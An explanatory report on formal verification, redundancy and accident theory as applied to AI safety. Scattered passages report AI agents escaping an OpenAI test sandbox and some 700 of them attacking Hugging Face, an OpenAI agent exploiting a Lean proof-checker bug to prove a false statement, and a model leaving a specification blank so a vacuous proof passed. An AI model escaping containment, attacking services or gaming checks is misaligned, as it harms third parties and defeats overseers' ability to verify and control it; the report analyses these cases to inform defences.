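Testers can try only some of a system's inputs, and an attacker can search for one they missed. A mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once, even if there are infinitely many. Computer scientists call the use of such proofs formal verification.

### What it takes to prove a program correct

A proof of correctness starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. It also needs a mathematical model of how the program runs, and of the program's surroundings if the specification covers them. The proof then shows that the program, as modelled, always meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

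Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort lists of numbers and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof checker would accept a proof that the program meets the specification, but the program would be useless. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Even then, a program that takes a century to sort ten numbers would pass, because the specification sets no time limit.

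A program that really sorts could take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its proper place among those already in order. To prove that this works for lists of any length, the programmer finds an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. Here, the invariant is that after *k* steps, the first *k* numbers are in order and the list still contains the original numbers. This is true at the start, when *k* is zero. If it is true after *k* steps, inserting the next number in its proper place makes it true after *k* + 1. So it is true at the end, when *k* is the length of the list. As *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains, proofs that a program never does something forbidden usually have the same structure. The invariant holds at the start, no step breaks it, and the forbidden event cannot happen while it holds.

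### Why no checker can settle every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program either way.

Henry Rice extended this in the 1950s to almost everything people want to know about programs. He proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

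The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve Turing's problem. Suppose that a program which runs forever without producing anything lacks the property, and that some program *Q* has it. To find out whether a program *M* ever stops, build a new program that first runs *M* with its output hidden and then behaves exactly like *Q*. If *M* stops, the new program has the property. If *M* never stops, the new program never reaches *Q*, so it lacks the property. Checking the new program for the property would therefore reveal whether *M* stops, and no method can do that for every *M*. If the program that runs forever does have the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

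Two papers from November 2026 apply such limits to AI agents. Kang and Kim discuss an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through a component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. No list of passed tests can prove a system safe, although a single working attack proves it unsafe. Kang and Kim also show that any automatic rule for ending the search for attacks will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well an AI system chooses which attacks to try.

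Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether an AI assistant's program may run. If the rule is never to perform a certain action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. But no set of rules that a machine can check will approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. To show how hard it can be to establish that a program is safe, the paper describes one that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. The gatekeeper cannot confirm even all the violations of two other rules, that a program must not leak a secret and that it must eventually answer every request. In the case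 of the second rule, a program that has not answered yet may just be slow.

Real computers have limited memory and time, so in principle a checker could examine every state they can reach. But a program with 300 bits of memory has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit doesn't help much either, because Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running the program up to that limit.

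Those programs are unusual. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps was enough to catch all the unsafe ones he could identify. But when he wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers, every checker that took less than the full time misjudged the program written to defeat it, at every time limit he tried. Random programs are not much like the code agents write, so the 128-step figure has no practical meaning. The contrast suggests that these limits matter most when someone, or some AI system, is trying to get past the checker.

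### A theorem about complex behaviour

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify all the acceptable behaviour of an AI system above a certain complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

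Hasan's records each contain an input, the system's output and the policy the output should follow. He proves that, for large enough *n*, no sound formal system can prove that a particular record both follows the policy and has a complexity above *n*. If one could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the record. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus the bits to write down *n*, and writing down *n* takes only about 20 bits when *n* is a million. The record's complexity would therefore be below *n*, which contradicts the proof.

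The proof is valid, but Hasan's conclusion does not follow from it. The theorem rules out proving both that a record is highly complex and that it follows the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that high complexity cannot be proved even on its own, but proving that a record follows the policy can be easy. If the policy is that a car must not exceed 30 miles per hour, a checker can read the speed in each record and certify every acceptable one, however complex the rest of the record is.

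### Is "safety-critical AI" a contradiction?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible. In Yao's account, safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, but people use AI precisely where nobody can make such a list.

Engineers try to list hazards thoroughly, but their standards do not assume a perfect list, and even aviation tolerates a low failure rate. An engineer can list "the brakes do not respond" as a hazard and provide a backup without knowing every cause.

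The claim about AI is too broad as well. Developers also use machine learning for small, well-defined tasks. Yao cites Reluplex, a method that researchers used in 2017 to prove properties of neural networks for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had only five inputs. Even in open-ended tasks, it can be much easier to write down what a system must not do than how it should do its job. For example, a speed limit takes one line, while nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture. Yao's argument is stronger for a general-purpose agent, because its developers cannot foresee every task it will receive or all the harm it could do.

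Yao supports the argument with several theorems. According to one, safe systems make up 0% of all possible systems, even if some error is allowed. Yao's own experiment contradicts this, because 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. The proof wrongly treats the systems that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

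The theorem about how hard safety is to verify has a better basis. Yao builds a system with *m* yes-or-no inputs from a logical formula, so that the system is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of inputs. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a "coNP-complete" problem. Anyone can check a combination that makes the formula false in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But no known method can always show in polynomial time that there is no such combination. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Verifying perfect safety is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as deciding whether a formula is always true.

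But an unsafe system of this kind may fail on only one of the 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible combinations of its *m* yes-or-no inputs, so the proof applies only to error limits below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. This threshold is just under one in a billion for 30 inputs and about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup> for 100. A limit of one in a billion is therefore outside the hard range for any system with 30 or more inputs, although Yao assumes it is inside that range for any sufficiently complex system. By the rule of three, three billion representative tests without a failure would support that limit, however many inputs the system has.

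Yao also describes verification time as growing exponentially, until it exceeds the age of the universe. But a problem can be coNP-complete without needing exponential time. People who inferred exponential time from coNP-completeness usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Large verification problems may still take impractically long, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to expect exponential time.

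Yao separately argues that the work needed to rule out failures grows exponentially, using a construction in which a secret cryptographic key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe. About half of all inputs cause one, so 20 random tests would miss them all only about once in a million tries. A system that failed only in response to one secret phrase would be much harder to catch.

Yao defends worst-case analysis because a capable AI system may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input. But the theorems about checkers and coNP concern the worst program, and developers can choose which program they build.

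### Programs designed to have a proof

Developers need to verify only the program they intend to use, and they can write it so that a proof is possible. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. It rules out crashes and many common security holes in the C code, but it assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code work correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors.

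CompCert, developed by Xavier Leroy, is a compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. A mathematical proof shows that these instructions do what the C code does, so any mistake in the C code remains after compilation. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. The errors they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover.

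A gatekeeper can use the same approach by accepting only programs that it can prove safe. Linux does this for small programs that users want to run inside its kernel. To guarantee that the programs it accepts are safe, its verifier has to reject some safe ones too. The theorems of Turing and Rice do not prevent this, because they apply only to checkers that must answer correctly for every program.

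Kang and Kim identify four places where a program with an accepted proof can still go wrong:

- The proof checker may have a bug. This happened in 2026 to Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking proofs. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one such bug to prove a false statement, and anyone who can do that can also "prove" that an unsafe program is safe. Lean's developers fixed the bug, and a second, independent checker can reduce this risk.
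- The mathematical theory in which people write the proof may contain a contradiction. No theory of the kind needed can prove its own consistency, though mathematicians have studied the common ones for a century without finding a contradiction.
- The specification may not express what people meant, as with the empty list.
- The model may not match the system that people actually use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a component that could do more than its designers had allowed for. A proof about the sandbox as its designers understood it could have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

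### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability limit that others can check. The paper argues that testing is not enough for powerful systems, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

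A simplified example shows what such a guarantee could look like. Suppose that a car's world model assumes that the brakes act within 0.2 seconds and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car will stop within:

0.2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5) metres

At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), this is 25.5 metres. The verifier can therefore prove that a car driving at that speed will not hit a stationary object it detects at least 25.5 metres ahead.

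On an icy road the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 59 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false. The guarantee also depends on the car detecting the object, which it does with software that learned from data. So an unfamiliar situation can still cause a crash, either because the world model is wrong or because the car doesn't detect what is ahead.

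The main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software.

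Proving safety is harder still in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Defenders of formal methods reply that a machine that makes DNA could meet a narrower specification, such as never producing certain known pathogens. That is much more feasible, but it would not stop someone from making a new pathogen.

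*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers the more general objection by arguing that a world model can be correct without being exact. The car's designers don't need to know how slippery each road is if they can be sure that the brakes will always slow the car at some minimum rate. They could assume icy-road braking everywhere, but the car would then have to drive at about 22 miles per hour instead of 34 on every road to be able to stop within 25.5 metres. A monitor could instead compare the car's actual braking with the model and switch to a more cautious mode if they differ. This would help on the rest of the journey, but the monitor may detect the ice only after the car has started to brake for a pedestrian.

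The response also corrects Dickson's description of the proposal's supporters as mostly seeking proof of a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and in some cases an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The example supports the use of mathematical models, but it also supports Dickson's view that engineering usually provides good estimates rather than guarantees.

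Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. This is true, but the new problem can be easier. Testing a claim about a car's minimum braking on many surfaces is simpler than testing everything the car might do. For a chatbot that could spread misinformation, nobody has a comparable claim to test, because the harm depends on how people interpret and use its answers.

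The specification raises a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system might have to avoid actions that could plausibly cause harm to a person, but admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of such an ambiguous concept must be incomplete. If so, a proof can guarantee that a system stays within particular limits, such as a maximum speed or dose, but not that it does no harm.

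### Proving what an agent cannot do

A language model can open a file or send a payment only by sending a request to ordinary software, which carries out the action. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify that software and assume nothing about the model, which may request any action the software offers, in any order. The guarantee therefore holds whether the model is honest or deceptive, and does not weaken as models become more capable. This approach also avoids modelling most of the world.

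They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small program for building agents. They proved that an agent using it can read files only in its assigned folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. A similar layer could have prevented the two agent failures described at the start of this report, by offering no command to delete a database and by blocking any purchase without a recorded confirmation.

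The guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world passes through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney exclude bugs in the operating system and hardware from the guarantee, and recommend using a sandbox as well. The layer must also offer the agent a narrow set of actions. If one of them is "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing. An agent allowed to edit a database can still enter the wrong figures, and one allowed to send messages can still lie in them. The method can rule out certain kinds of harm, but an agent can still make mistakes with the power it needs to be useful.

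### Proofs written by AI

Verified software is rare partly because of the labor it requires, such as the 20 person-years spent on seL4. AI systems are quickly reducing that labor. In October 2026, according to Kang and Kim, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, many with proofs in Lean. People can use such proofs even if the AI system that wrote them is unreliable, because a proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step.

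Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two small agents. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, and the final proofs took a few seconds to check. These agents are far simpler than an operating system, so comparing them with seL4 doesn't show how much work the models saved.

The experiment also produced a real case of the empty-list problem. The researchers supplied a template for the safety rules, but it did not fit an agent that looked up information in documents. In the runs where the AI could see this agent's code, the AI left the relevant part of the record blank. The rule that every recorded action must be allowed was then true because there were no recorded actions. The proof passed the final check and all three tests the researchers had designed to catch bad specifications,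 although nothing was monitoring what the agent did.

Moon and Varshney propose another test, which would require each safety rule to apply to at least one thing the agent can do. This would catch a blank record, but not a rule that gives the agent access to the wrong folder. Someone has to know which files the agent was supposed to read to notice that mistake.

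## Can unreliable parts be combined into a reliable whole?

Developers rarely have a proof that covers everything an AI system does, but they can combine several systems that each fail sometimes, so that one makes up for another's mistakes. Computer engineers and aircraft makers have long relied on this approach. How well it works depends mainly on whether the parts fail at different times.

### How errors add up over many steps

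Combining parts can also make a system less reliable. An AI agent that repairs a program or arranges a trip takes many actions in a row, and one bad action can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody corrects errors, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 99.9% success per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%.

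| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

These figures are too pessimistic for many real tasks, because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. A programming agent that runs its code and sees it crash loses only a little time. The formula fits tasks where errors go unnoticed or cannot be undone.

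### Voting

Suppose that three components do the same job, each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The first term is the probability that exactly two components are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. The system errs about 0.03% of the time, over 30 times less often than a single component. With five components, the error rate drops to about 0.001%.

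The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. Von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, allowed for the possibility that the part which counts the votes also fails. If each of three components errs with probability η and the vote counter with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability:

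ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Even if the three components are perfect, the error rate is still ε, so the system can be no more reliable than its last vote counter. Von Neumann then considered a long chain of votes, each taking its inputs from earlier ones. If ε is below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above ε, at about 10% when ε is 8%, for example. If ε is above one in six, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. His full proof, which covers any network of components, needed a stricter limit of 0.73%.

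The network in this proof needs about three times as many components for each further step in the calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would need more components than the number of electrons then thought to be in the universe. A second method replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which errs in 0.5% of its operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need about 14,000 copies of everything. With 25% more copies, it would be 1,600 times more reliable. He assumed a fixed error rate that did not depend on the input or on earlier events, and called this "an unrealistic assumption".

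### A million steps without an error

The strongest case for flawless performance by language models comes from an experiment in November 2025. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2<sup>20</sup> − 1). Earlier that year, other researchers had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero with more.

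Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves and sent the model a separate request for each. Each request contained the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next request. This kept each request short. When a model works through the whole puzzle in one go, it has to use a growing record of its own moves, and its accuracy falls.

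The researchers then had the model answer each request several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer gets ahead by *k* votes first with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error in roughly one answer in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

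| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move 1,000 times less likely, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total computation grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only a little faster than the task itself. Giving each request more moves to make would have taken more computation overall, because the chance of getting a whole sequence right falls exponentially with its length.

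The third part of the method was to discard, before the vote, any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur at the same steps, where they could outvote correct answers. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong at many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding such answers removed some of these double errors, though one difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting.

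The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. By the rule of three, one perfect run is consistent with an error rate of up to about three wrong moves per million, and at that rate a second run would have only a 5% chance of being perfect. The evidence that the system would usually succeed therefore comes from the formula and the error rates the researchers measured beforehand. Encouragingly, in two tests on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong in both.

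The puzzle suited this method because each step was small and had exactly one right answer, so the software could count votes by looking for identical replies. The request also told the model how to solve the puzzle, and the researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could have done the same job. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, and left testing whether models can make one to later work. Their early attempts to have models split up the multiplication of large numbers themselves were promising. But nobody knows how to divide a medical diagnosis or the design of a bridge into a million steps that each have one obvious answer.

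### When components fail together

Voting helps much less if the components share some errors. Suppose again that three components each err 1% of the time, but that a tenth of these errors affect all three at once. All three are then wrong together 0.1% of the time. Their separate errors, at a rate of 0.9% each, produce a wrong majority another 0.02% of the time. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate for independent errors. This is still about an eighth of a single component's error rate, but adding more components cannot bring it below 0.1%.

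Software engineers hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the errors would be independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

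The 27 versions then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some students had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Others had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

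The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that engineers who assume independence will overestimate how reliable the method makes a system, not that the method was useless.

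When the required failure rate is very low, engineers cannot establish by testing that two versions of a program fail independently, because joint failures take as long to rule out as failures of a single program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

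Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why even programmers who never communicate make the same mistakes: some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems. If *b*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the probabilities that two systems fail on input *x*, the probability that both fail is:

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

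The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of three programs fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails 1% of the time, as in the first example. On a hard input, each program is no better than a coin toss, and neither is the majority vote. The vote is therefore wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single program. If each program failed on more than half of the hard inputs, the vote would be wrong more often than a single program.

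### Voting among language models

AI has made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million further test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

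Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single version. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version. It failed 10,469 times, which added 218 to the average of 387 failures per version. The other 47 versions averaged 173. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. The remaining failures came largely from a shared mistake about geometry. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be huge even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code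 written by several companies' models.

A larger study found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems. After they removed programs that failed basic tests, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a majority vote of three 90% and a majority vote of five 91%. These gains were only 43% to 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that share dropped below 30%. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference.

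Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary ones. Voting was therefore least useful in the unusual situations where a backup is most needed. The study used many small or older models and left out very easy and very hard problems, so its percentages may not hold for the newest systems. It is also unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In this study, the stronger models' errors were less like those of the others, but Ghanem cites earlier research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

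Majority voting can do worse than one good model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting gives no way to tell which one.

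This comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage because weak models' votes counted as much as strong ones'. The majority vote did beat the average model, which scored about 75%. But 15 models of that quality would have reached about 98% by voting if their errors had been independent, so most of the possible gain was lost.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect for numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. They asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. With 30 copies, the typical error fell by only 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%. The copies had mostly made the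 same error. If a share ρ of the variation in errors is common to all copies, then *N* copies are worth only this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

In this study ρ was typically about 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own for three rounds removed 93% of their disagreement but did not reduce the error they shared, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Mixing different models helped somewhat, but no mixture did better than the best model alone.

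These results are compatible with the million-step experiment. GPT-4.1 mini could make each move correctly but occasionally made mistakes, and voting is very good at removing random mistakes. It cannot correct a mistake that appears in most of the votes. To tell which kind of error they face, developers can ask a model the same questions repeatedly and count how often it gets the same ones wrong.

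They can also use checks that work differently from the system they are checking. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis software and formal proof can restore independence for the types of fault they cover, because they do not learn from the same data as the model. A mistake in the specification would still pass all of these checks. They can also treat disagreement between programs as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe two separately written programs that controlled parts of the Airbus A310's wing. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue safely without it. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. This approach requires a safe state to fall back on, and it does not help when both programs make the same mistake.

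### Normal accidents

The calculations so far concern parts that do the same job, but accidents in large systems often begin with small faults in parts that do different jobs. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because of how their parts are connected. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are a natural result of the system's design, even if they are rare.

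In Perrow's theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to these accidents. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone understands what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

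His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The reactor was losing water, but the operators thought it had too much, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the plant's designers had prepared for most of them individually.

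Perrow argued that safeguards also make a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. In 1966, a piece of metal came loose from a safety device in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The builders had added the device late in the design. Knight and Leveson similarly point out that redundancy can lower reliability because it adds components that can fail. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration disabled a part and both of its spares.

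Perrow's theory is hard to test. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to say that the system had too much of both. Most accidents, as he accepted, have more ordinary causes, such as the failure of a single part or poor maintenance. He also claimed that an accident will happen eventually, without specifying how often. A system could have a normal accident once in 10,000 years and still be safe enough to use.

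### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They looked at American air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous, complicated work with very few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

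One of Perrow's main arguments was that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and that no organisation can provide both. The Berkeley researchers found that some organisations switch between the two. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give orders down the chain of command, but during busy flight operations whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Several people watch each landing and listen to the same radio channels. The crew trains constantly and treats small mistakes as warnings.

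The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He first expected the high-reliability theory to fit better, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. But he found a long series of near misses, some of them caused by safeguards. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an American early-warning radar station in Greenland. It was there partly so that its crew could check whether the station had been attacked if contact with the station was lost. If a weapon had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

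The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow claimed that certain systems can never be free of serious accidents, while the Berkeley group showed that well-run organisations can make such accidents rare. Those organisations needed a great deal of money, training and practice with equipment that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the people who supervise them have much less time to learn how each one fails.

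### Interacting faults in AI systems

Some recent AI failures resemble the accidents that Perrow described. Waymo's school-bus failures began when a software update interacted with an older feature, though each was reasonable by itself. In the January 12 violation, the remote assistant who served as the human backup contributed to the failure by giving the car a wrong answer. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 also did so through a component with a legitimate purpose.

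These cases fit the theory, but they do not show that such accidents are unavoidable. Waymo traced the interaction and changed the software, and a component with fewer powers might have contained the agents. The cases do show why testing parts separately is not enough. Knight and Leveson note that many faults in large programs lie in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover.

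This also limits the million-step method. Meyerson and colleagues expect that splitting work among many narrow agents will make AI safer, since each agent sees little and can do little, and people can check each step. But every split also requires one agent to pass information to the next. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next agent needed to know only the position of the disks. In a hospital or a software company, an agent could do its own step perfectly but fail to pass on something that matters five steps later. The puzzle also set no limit on how many answers the system could generate before each move.

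As a safeguard, AI developers increasingly use a second AI system to check the first one's work. Such checkers can be very useful. Ghanem reports that in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fully automatic systems found 54 of the 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted in software, as well as 18 previously unknown ones. But a test with planted flaws does not show whether a checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the model's own flaws that the checker misses by the share of flaws from elsewhere that it misses. A ratio of one would mean that the two systems fail independently, and a higher ratio that they tend to fail together. If a checker misses 14% of planted flaws but 42% of those made by the model it supervises, the ratio is three, and three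 times as many of the model's flaws will get through as the test with planted flaws suggested.

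## Does improvement depend on failure?

A flaw that gets past the designers, the tests and every checker stays in the system until something reveals it. Many people conclude that complex systems improve only by failing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Designers cannot foresee every fault in a complex system.
2. A fault they have not foreseen shows itself only by causing a failure.
3. So people arrive at a reliable system only after many versions that failed.

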